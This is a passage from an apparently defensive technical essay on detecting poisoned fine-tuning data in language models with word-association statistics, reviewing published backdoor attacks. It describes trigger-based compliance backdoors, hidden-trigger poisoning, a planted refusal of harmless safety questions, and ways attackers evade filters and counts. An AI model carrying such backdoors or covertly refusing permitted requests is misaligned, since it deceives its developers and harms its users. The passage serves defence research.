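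For topics, the defender can group questions by meaning and score each group, but the result depends heavily on group size. If the planted questions fall into a group with 2,000 clean ones, 11.8 percent of the group's answers carry the flag and its PMI is 3.6 bits. If the group has 20,000 clean questions, the PMI is just under 1 bit, the same as for "please" in the original example. Counting at several sizes helps, and testing even a million groups would raise the *z* threshold only to about 5.6. The defender can also group questions using concept features from sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal state into interpretable parts. But topics differ in how often they attract bad answers even without poisoning, so questions about explosives will lead the list for harmful compliance in almost any corpus.

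The model may also learn a broader concept than the attacker intended. Hughes and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B using phrases that refer to Joe Biden, and found that "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also triggered it, up to 97 percent of the time. A defender who counts names in the data would find Biden but underestimate the range of inputs that trigger the backdoor. This breadth also gives an ordinary tester a better chance of finding the backdoor by accident.

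### Triggers that are absent from the data

In an inductive backdoor, the model infers the trigger from a pattern in its training data without having seen the trigger itself. Suppose the planted questions mention 3 March, 5 May or 7 July and have gibberish answers, while questions with other dates have normal ones. A model that picks up the rule might also give gibberish answers to questions that mention 9 September. Pointwise mutual information can't score that date if it never occurs in the data. In this example, though, the three planted dates would score very highly, and the defender could remove the pattern by removing their examples, without learning what the trigger was.

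That rescue fails if the planted examples share nothing visible with the trigger. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, wanted a classifier to label any sentence about a certain James Bond film positive. They computed which training examples would move the model's weights toward this behavior, and required that the examples share no token with the film's title. This produced texts such as "j flows brilliantly; a regret in injustice is a big fat waste of time", labeled "positive". Fifty of them among 67,439 film reviews made the classifier mislabel 49 percent of negative sentences about the film. Fifty examples that did contain the title raised this to 100 percent.

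Counting how often each token occurs with each label would not connect these examples with James Bond. It might still reveal a token like "j" if the search had put it in enough of them, since about 23 occurrences, all positive, would be significant when the labels are balanced. Wallace and colleagues also tried to find the examples by looking for improbable text or for texts whose internal representations resemble those of the misclassified sentences. About half of the planted examples were easy to find, but finding 90 percent required inspecting a large part of the training set.

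Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, did something similar in pretraining, so that a dataset's owner could prove that someone had trained a model on it. They chose a secret prompt and response, each a sequence of random tokens, and crafted texts that change the weights in much the same way as training on the secret would. Neither sequence appears in the data. These texts made up less than 0.005 percent of the tokens, and the models had up to 1.4 billion parameters. After training, the secret response ranked among a model's 20 most likely next tokens far more often than expected by chance, with a p-value as low as 10⁻¹⁴ for a model of 360 million parameters. When they instead planted tokens from the prompt alongside tokens from the response, which creates an association that counting could detect, the p-value was no lower than 10⁻⁴.

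This is the clearest evidence against the idea that whatever a model learns must show up in the counts. The attack is still far from practical, because a response among the top 20 candidates is not one the model would normally give, and the attacker must know the model's architecture and tokenizer. The crafted texts probably also look unnatural. If so, a filter for improbable text would be a better defence than any word score.

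A few attacks use no trigger in the input. Gan, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels*, choose one test sentence and plant correctly labelled training sentences that the model represents in nearly the same way, which makes the model misclassify the chosen sentence. This leaves no recurring word to count, but each attack affects only that sentence. *You Are the Trigger* also mentions a backdoor that activates when someone fine-tunes the model. Scoring every feature of every prompt would not reveal this trigger, because it is not in the prompts.

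## Deciding which outputs are anomalous in language-model data

Pointwise mutual information can be computed using the labels in a classifier's dataset, but a chatbot's fine-tuning set contains only free text. The defender therefore needs a way to flag anomalous outputs, usually a classifier or a judge model, which makes mistakes. It also flags only the kinds of bad output the defender thought of, and several recent attacks plant outputs that a harm detector would not be expected to flag.

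### How the judge's errors shrink the score

Suppose a share *q* of the outputs are truly anomalous. The judge flags a share *r* of these (its recall) and a share *f* of the normal ones (its false-positive rate). Suppose also that the trigger is pure, meaning every output that comes with it is anomalous, and that the judge has the same recall on these outputs as on other anomalous ones.

The judge then flags a share *r* of the examples that contain the trigger. Across the whole corpus it flags a share *rq* correctly and a share *f*(1 − *q*) by mistake. The trigger's PMI is the logarithm of the ratio between the two flag rates:

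$$\mathrm{PMI}=\log_2\frac{r}{rq+f(1-q)}$$

If 1 output in 1,000 is anomalous, the trigger's PMI is 10 bits with a perfect judge. It falls to 6.2 bits with a judge that has a recall of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The table shows how each kind of error contributes to the drop.

| Recall | False-positive rate | Share of flags that are correct | PMI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 10.0 |
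| 80% | 0.1% | 44% | 8.8 |
| 80% | 1% | 7.4% | 6.2 |
| 40% | 1% | 3.8% | 5.3 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.8% | 3.0 |

Halving the recall lowers the PMI by less than one bit, but raising the false-positive rate from 1 to 10 percent lowers it by more than three. Normal outputs outnumber anomalous ones by 999 to 1, so even a 1 percent false-positive rate produces about 12 false flags for every correct one.

The third column determines the loss exactly. The judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, equals *rq* / (*rq* + *f*(1 − *q*)), so the formula can also be written as log₂(precision / *q*). A perfect judge gives log₂(1 / *q*), so errors lower the trigger's score by log₂(1 / precision) bits. If half the flags are correct, the loss is one bit. The judge that Lai and colleagues used to look for unauthorised actions was right about 1 flag in 22, which would lower the score by 4.5 bits.

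A defender who can adjust the judge's strictness should therefore accept some misses to avoid false alarms, unless the attacker planted very few examples. Suppose the florbix corpus contained only 10 planted pairs, along with the 750 accidental ones. A strict judge with a recall of 30 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.05 percent would flag about three of the 10. The probability of that by chance is about 1 in 400,000, too high to pass the correction for 50,000 words. The more lenient judge, with 80 percent recall and 1 percent false positives, would flag about eight, and florbix would pass easily.

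With all 250 planted pairs in the data, florbix still stands out when the judge is poor. The lenient judge lowers its PMI from 6.6 to 5.5 bits and its *z* from 157 to about 93. Even a judge that caught only one in ten gibberish answers, with the same false-positive rate, would flag about 25 florbix pairs, compared with about three expected by chance.

These calculations assume that the judge's false alarms are spread evenly over the normal outputs, but in practice they probably cluster. In the example with 1 anomalous output in 1,000, if the judge wrongly flags 30 percent of harmless answers about overdoses, the word "overdose" scores 4.8 bits, not far below the trigger's 6.2. A defender can check for such false alarms by reading a sample of the flagged examples for each high-scoring word, or by repeating the count with a different judge. If a word scores highly with only one judge, the score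 may be due to that judge's errors.

### Answered and refused requests

The best data for a defender contains both harmful requests that the assistant refused and similar ones that it answered. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez et al., 2026) describes a poisoned fine-tuning set of this kind. In 400 examples, a harmful request contains a rare trigger word and the response complies. In another 400, the same requests appear without the trigger and the response is a refusal.

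After training on such data, four models with up to 7 billion parameters complied with 86 to 95 percent of triggered requests but still refused 79 to 99 percent of untriggered ones.

Suppose a judge flags every response that complies. Half of the 800 responses are flagged, so the trigger's PMI is log₂(1 / 0.5), or 1 bit, the most that any word can reach at this base rate. The rule of thumb that ignores pairs below 3 bits would discard it. But the trigger still ranks first, because its *z* is 20 and every word in the requests themselves appears equally often with flagged and unflagged responses, so it scores exactly zero.

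A real fine-tuning set would also contain harmless examples. The next table compares three versions of the data, assuming a perfect judge that flags only harmful compliance. "Topic word" means a word, such as "hack", that appears only in harmful requests.

| Data | Trigger (bits) | Topic word (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 answered, 400 refused | 1.0 | 0 |
| The same, with 9,200 harmless examples | 4.6 | 3.6 |
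| 400 answered, none refused, 9,600 harmless | 4.6 | 4.6 |

Adding harmless examples raises the scores of both the trigger and "hack" but leaves the gap between them at one bit. Without the refusals, the gap disappears because "hack" then occurs only with harmful answers, just as the trigger does. A measure that gives more weight to frequent words, such as G², would still rank the trigger first, because the trigger occurs in all 400 planted examples while most topic words occur in only a few dozen. An attacker could remove that advantage too by dividing the examples among ten triggers.

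The attacker has a strong reason to include the refusals. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, note that fine-tuning on explicit harmful answers can make a model comply with harmful requests even without the trigger, which ordinary safety testing would detect. Refusals teach the model to comply only when the trigger is present. They hide the backdoor from testers, but they also help a defender who counts how often phrases and outputs occur together. Hughes and colleagues also paired triggered compliance with untriggered refusals in their attacks on refusal behaviour.

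In a large mixed corpus, a defender can recover the cleaner comparison in the first row by selecting the harmful requests and counting only within them. The trigger's PMI falls to about 1 bit again, but most topic words fall to about zero. This requires one classifier for requests and another for refusals, and both tasks are easier than judging how harmful an answer is. The method works only if the corpus contains enough refusals, whether the attacker or the developer added them.

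### Planted outputs that look harmless

A judge that detects harmful text cannot flag planted outputs that contain none. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on data in which some harmful requests ended with a trigger word and had the one-word response "Sure". The rest of the 1,000 to 10,000 examples were refused harmful requests and ordinary instructions. None of the responses contained anything harmful.

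After training with about 50 planted examples, two Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters began nearly every answer to a new triggered request with "Sure", and went on to give a harmful answer in 60 to 80 percent of cases. Without the trigger, the smaller model gave a harmful answer less than 15 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to reply "Sure" just as reliably but then stopped, so its attack success rate was close to zero. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to stronger safety training. None of these models is recent, so the results don't establish how a current model would respond.

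A judge that reads only the responses would flag none of the planted ones, so the trigger would never appear on the list. A judge that also reads the requests might flag "Sure" as agreement to do something harmful, but it might still miss the planted examples if their requests were harmless. Tan and colleagues tested such a backdoor by removing the harmful requests from the data and pairing the trigger with harmless ones. The 1-billion-parameter Llama still gave harmful answers to about 20 percent of requests with the trigger, compared with 5 percent of those without it. This weaker backdoor required about 150 planted examples.

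The trigger is still just as strongly associated with the response. If "Sure" is the complete response in 50 of 5,000 examples and the trigger appears in exactly those 50, its PMI with that response is 6.6 bits. Tan and colleagues suggest looking for many different prompts that share a one-word response, and for words that recur at the start or end of prompts. A defender can do both by treating every repeated response as a separate flag.

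Testing every word against every repeated response multiplies the number of tests, but a rare word can still pass the corrected significance threshold. With 50,000 words and 1,000 repeated responses, a word needs only five occurrences to pass, if all five are with a response that makes up 1 percent of the data. The resulting list would also contain many innocent pairs, such as "hack" with a stock refusal. The method would miss longer or more varied replies, although their opening word might still be enough to flag them.

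Poisoned benchmark data raise a similar problem. Developers often train on data that improve a model's score on a public test, which gives an attacker a way to get planted examples adopted. The planted outputs in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) look like ordinary mistakes. On multiple-choice exam questions, the poisoned model picks the first option when the format of the answer options changes. It labels any tweet that mentions AI "negative". It also refuses harmless but risky-sounding questions about self-harm prevention or drug safety.

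Wu and colleagues poisoned 2 to 10 percent of the data and tested two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. Benchmark scores rose in all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario, and the attack success rate was at least 82 percent. They ran each combination only once.

A harm judge would rate all of these outputs as acceptable, and would probably rate a refusal as especially safe, so the defender needs a different flag for each task. For exam questions, the chosen option can serve as the label. If the four options are otherwise equally common and 5 percent of the data is poisoned, the trigger has a PMI of about 1.8 bits with option A. However, the trigger depends on punctuation, which many word counters discard before counting. The tweets are already labeled, and words related to AI should have high PMI with "negative", although a reviewer might conclude that people dislike AI. For the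 risky-sounding questions, the defender has to flag refusals and then decide whether the many refusals about drug safety reflect an attack or an overcautious developer.

Filters that look for unnatural text also failed. Wu and colleagues first used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to score how improbable each input was, and allowed up to 5 percent false positives. This caught 2.8 percent of the poisoned exam questions and none of the poisoned examples in the other two tasks. On average, the poisoned inputs were more predictable than the clean ones.

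A second filter flagged outputs that were still hard for the model to predict after two rounds of training on the poisoned data. It ranked almost every poisoned example below the clean ones, with a ROC-AUC of 0.029 on the exam questions and 0.000 on the other tasks. A score of zero means the ranking was completely reversed, so flagging the easiest outputs instead would have separated the two groups perfectly. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that filtering in the opposite direction may help. This could also flag outputs without any knowledge of what the attacker wants. But stock phrases and duplicated answers are easy to predict too, and nobody seems to have combined such a flag with word counts.

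### A poor filter can still be a useful flag

Furukawa and Oprea (2026) study a more encouraging example, topic-triggered poisoning, in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*. A contributor who wants to extract the questions that other people submitted to the same fine-tuning set plants examples that pair a request for a question on some topic with an ordinary question on that topic. After training, the model responds to similar requests by reproducing other contributors' questions. With 50 planted examples, the share of questions that the attacker could recover almost word for word from a 14-billion-parameter model rose from 2.4 to 8.8 percent.

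A planted response in this attack is just a maths problem. Furukawa and Oprea tried three anomaly detectors and a judge model on a mixture of 100 poisoned and 5,040 clean examples. The judge assessed each example for safety, privacy and relevance to the task, and its F1 score was 0.024. CVDD, a detector that learns what normal text looks like and scores departures from it, did best. Applied to the responses alone, it reached an F1 of 0.378, with 36.9 percent precision and 38.8 percent recall.

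Furukawa and Oprea conclude that filtering is largely ineffective, and they are right about using it to remove the poison. CVDD left more than 60 percent of the planted examples in place, and 50 were enough for the attack. But the same detector would work quite well for flagging outputs to count. Its precision of 36.9 percent would lower a pure trigger's PMI by 1.4 bits, from 5.7 to 4.3. It would flag about 39 of every 100 examples that contain the trigger, compared with two expected by chance. Once the defender had used the count to identify the feature, they could remove all the planted examples that contain it, including those the detector missed.

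The judge model would be useless even for this purpose. Only 1.7 percent of its flags were correct, slightly below the poisoned share of the data, which is the accuracy expected from random selection, so a trigger would score about zero.

This calculation is not a test, because Furukawa and Oprea did not count how often features of the prompts occur with flagged responses. The calculation also requires a feature that the planted prompts share. The feature most likely to stand out is the request for a question, which all the planted prompts make and which is probably rare among people who submit maths problems to be solved. The topics are less likely to stand out because they vary and also occur in clean prompts.

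### Traits that leave no visible sign

In subliminal learning, no judge could find the trait by reading the outputs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original 2025 experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything besides numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named cats much more often than before, although its training data never mentioned animals.

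Nief and colleagues found that the student's behaviour depended heavily on its system prompt. They trained students on 10,000 examples from a teacher with a preference for wolves. One group was trained throughout with the Qwen model's standard system prompt. At the most effective setting, these students mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of their answers when given the same prompt, but in only 12.9 percent when the prompt was empty, compared with 8.9 percent for the original model.

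The system prompt therefore acts somewhat like a trigger, but the defender cannot find it by counting. When a feature appears in every training example, the share of its examples that are flagged is the same as in the whole corpus, so its PMI with any flag is always zero. The defender also has no basis for flagging some outputs as anomalous, since every output is a list of numbers.

There is still a statistical trace, but a defender cannot detect it from the data alone. Nief and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues, who found that the effect came from positions where the teacher and the student would have predicted different numbers. Leaving those positions out of training eliminated the effect. Finding them requires access to the teacher, which a defender with a suspect dataset is unlikely to have.

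Subliminal learning does not currently seem to be a practical way to plant a backdoor. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights. It appeared only with LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains a small addition to the weights, and only when that addition was neither too small nor too large. They found no effect in Llama 3.1. But Cloud and colleagues reliably found it in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so these findings may not apply to those models.

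### Counting without an output flag

A defender can describe every output in terms of thousands of concepts and look for concepts that correlate with a particular kind of prompt, without deciding in advance which outputs are bad. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, by Nick Jiang, Xiaoqing Sun and colleagues, does this using the internal state of a language model as it processes the data.

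At each token, that state is a long list of numbers, **x**. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts it into an even longer list, **a**, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds the original from it:

$$\mathbf a=\sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\mathbf x+\mathbf b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf x}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\mathbf a$$

The network learns the two matrices *W* and the offset **b**, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Training rewards an accurate copy **x̂** and penalises nonzero entries in **a**, so each entry tends to become active for one recognisable concept, such as dogs or mathematical notation. Another language model names the concept by comparing passages that activate the entry with passages that don't.

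The study used an autoencoder with 65,536 such features, trained on the internal states of Llama 3.3 70B. A feature counts as present in a text if it is active on any token. The model that reads the texts does not have to be the suspect model, because it is only used to label the data.

The researchers then computed the NPMI of pairs of features. Most high scores are uninteresting because they come from related features, such as dogs and pets. They kept only pairs with high NPMI but very different descriptions. In their tests with planted texts on a larger corpus, for example, the NPMI had to exceed 0.8 and the similarity of the descriptions had to be below 0.2.

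To check the method, researchers added 10 artificial texts with an unusual combination of features to 990 ordinary ones. In one version, the added texts were in Croatian and full of emojis, and in another they discussed the rules of baseball in slang. The method recovered the planted combinations. A language model that read the same texts and listed up to 10 surprising correlations found these combinations only some of the time, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the texts.

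The gap was wider with larger corpora and rarer combinations. The researchers split 10,000 texts into ten batches and asked the language model to examine each one. When 0.2 percent of the texts were planted, the model missed three of the four planted correlations in every batch and found the fourth in one batch. The autoencoder method still found pairs related to the planted texts. But these tests concerned features that occur together in one document, so they don't establish how well the method connects a prompt with its response.

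The researchers did make that connection in a study of Tülu 3, the open model mentioned earlier. In 10,000 of its fine-tuning examples, prompts with features for maths, lists and mathematical notation tended to have responses with a feature for "hope". The researchers read the examples and found that the responses ended with "I hope it is correct". A language model that searched the same data for correlations missed this correlation.

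The researchers then compared maths prompts whose responses contained the phrase with those whose responses did not. This suggested five features that might trigger the phrase, so they tested the trained model on new prompts that varied those features. Problems with several parts and a named character triggered the phrase most reliably. Some coding questions of the same form triggered it too, although the association came from maths prompts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is from the same family but did not have this fine-tuning, never used the phrase.

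This was a by-product of how the data was generated, not an attack. The developers had given the phrase as a formatting instruction to the model that generated the examples, and it is unclear whether they intended Tülu 3 to learn it. The case still shows that counting can uncover a conditional behaviour in a language model without anyone specifying the output, and that testing the model can then confirm it.

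The method is likely to produce many more patterns that aren't backdoors than a count that uses a flag. A flag for gibberish rules out almost every association in the corpus, and without one they all remain candidates. In 5,000 passages from a general text collection, the high-scoring pairs linked question-and-answer text with software, because much of that text came from a programming forum. In 5,000 internet comments, they linked offensive language with race, gender and religion. A defender would have to review such pairs by hand or with a judge model.

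Chance matches between rare features are also a bigger problem, because two features that each occur once, in the same example, get the highest possible NPMI. With 5,000 one-off features in the prompts and 5,000 in the responses, about 2,500 such pairs would arise by chance in 10,000 examples. Requiring a minimum count removes most of these matches. If the same number of features each occurred exactly twice, we would expect only about 0.5 pairs to share both examples by chance.

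The autoencoder may also lack the features that matter most. Only 61,521 of its 65,536 features had descriptions, and the researchers suggest this is because Goodfire, which published the autoencoder, removed many harmful ones. An autoencoder without a feature for instructions on making weapons would be a poor tool for finding harmful compliance. In a prompt, a made-up word such as "florbix" might activate only a vague feature for unfamiliar words.

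Counting how often ordinary words in the prompts occur with concept features in the responses would avoid the second problem. With 50,000 words and 61,521 features, there are about 3.1 billion pairs. If a response feature occurs in 1 percent of the examples, a word that always occurs with it can pass the corrected test after only six occurrences. This method could plausibly link a trigger to one-word agreement, refusals or responses that are questions, without anyone deciding beforehand that those outputs were suspicious. It would still miss subliminal learning, which leaves no telling word or visible concept.

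### The lack of direct tests

No published study appears to have computed PMI between prompt tokens and harmful completions in a poisoned language-model corpus. He et al. and Afane et al. both relied on the labels in classification data.

Raghuram and colleagues come closest, because their log ratio covers every combination of input word and output token, so in principle it needs no judge. But they worked with sentiment tasks, not harmful answers. The autoencoder study has free-text prompts and responses and uses NPMI, but its fine-tuning data contained no planted backdoor.

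The experiment would need little computing power and no new attack. Makhlouf and colleagues have published their code and datasets, so a researcher could mix their 800 examples into ordinary chat data, flag the responses with several judges and record where the trigger ranks. The important comparison would be between a perfect flag and a real judge's flag, because the formula above predicts the difference only if the judge's mistakes do not cluster around particular words. Measuring this clustering on clean chat data would be useful even without a poisoned corpus.
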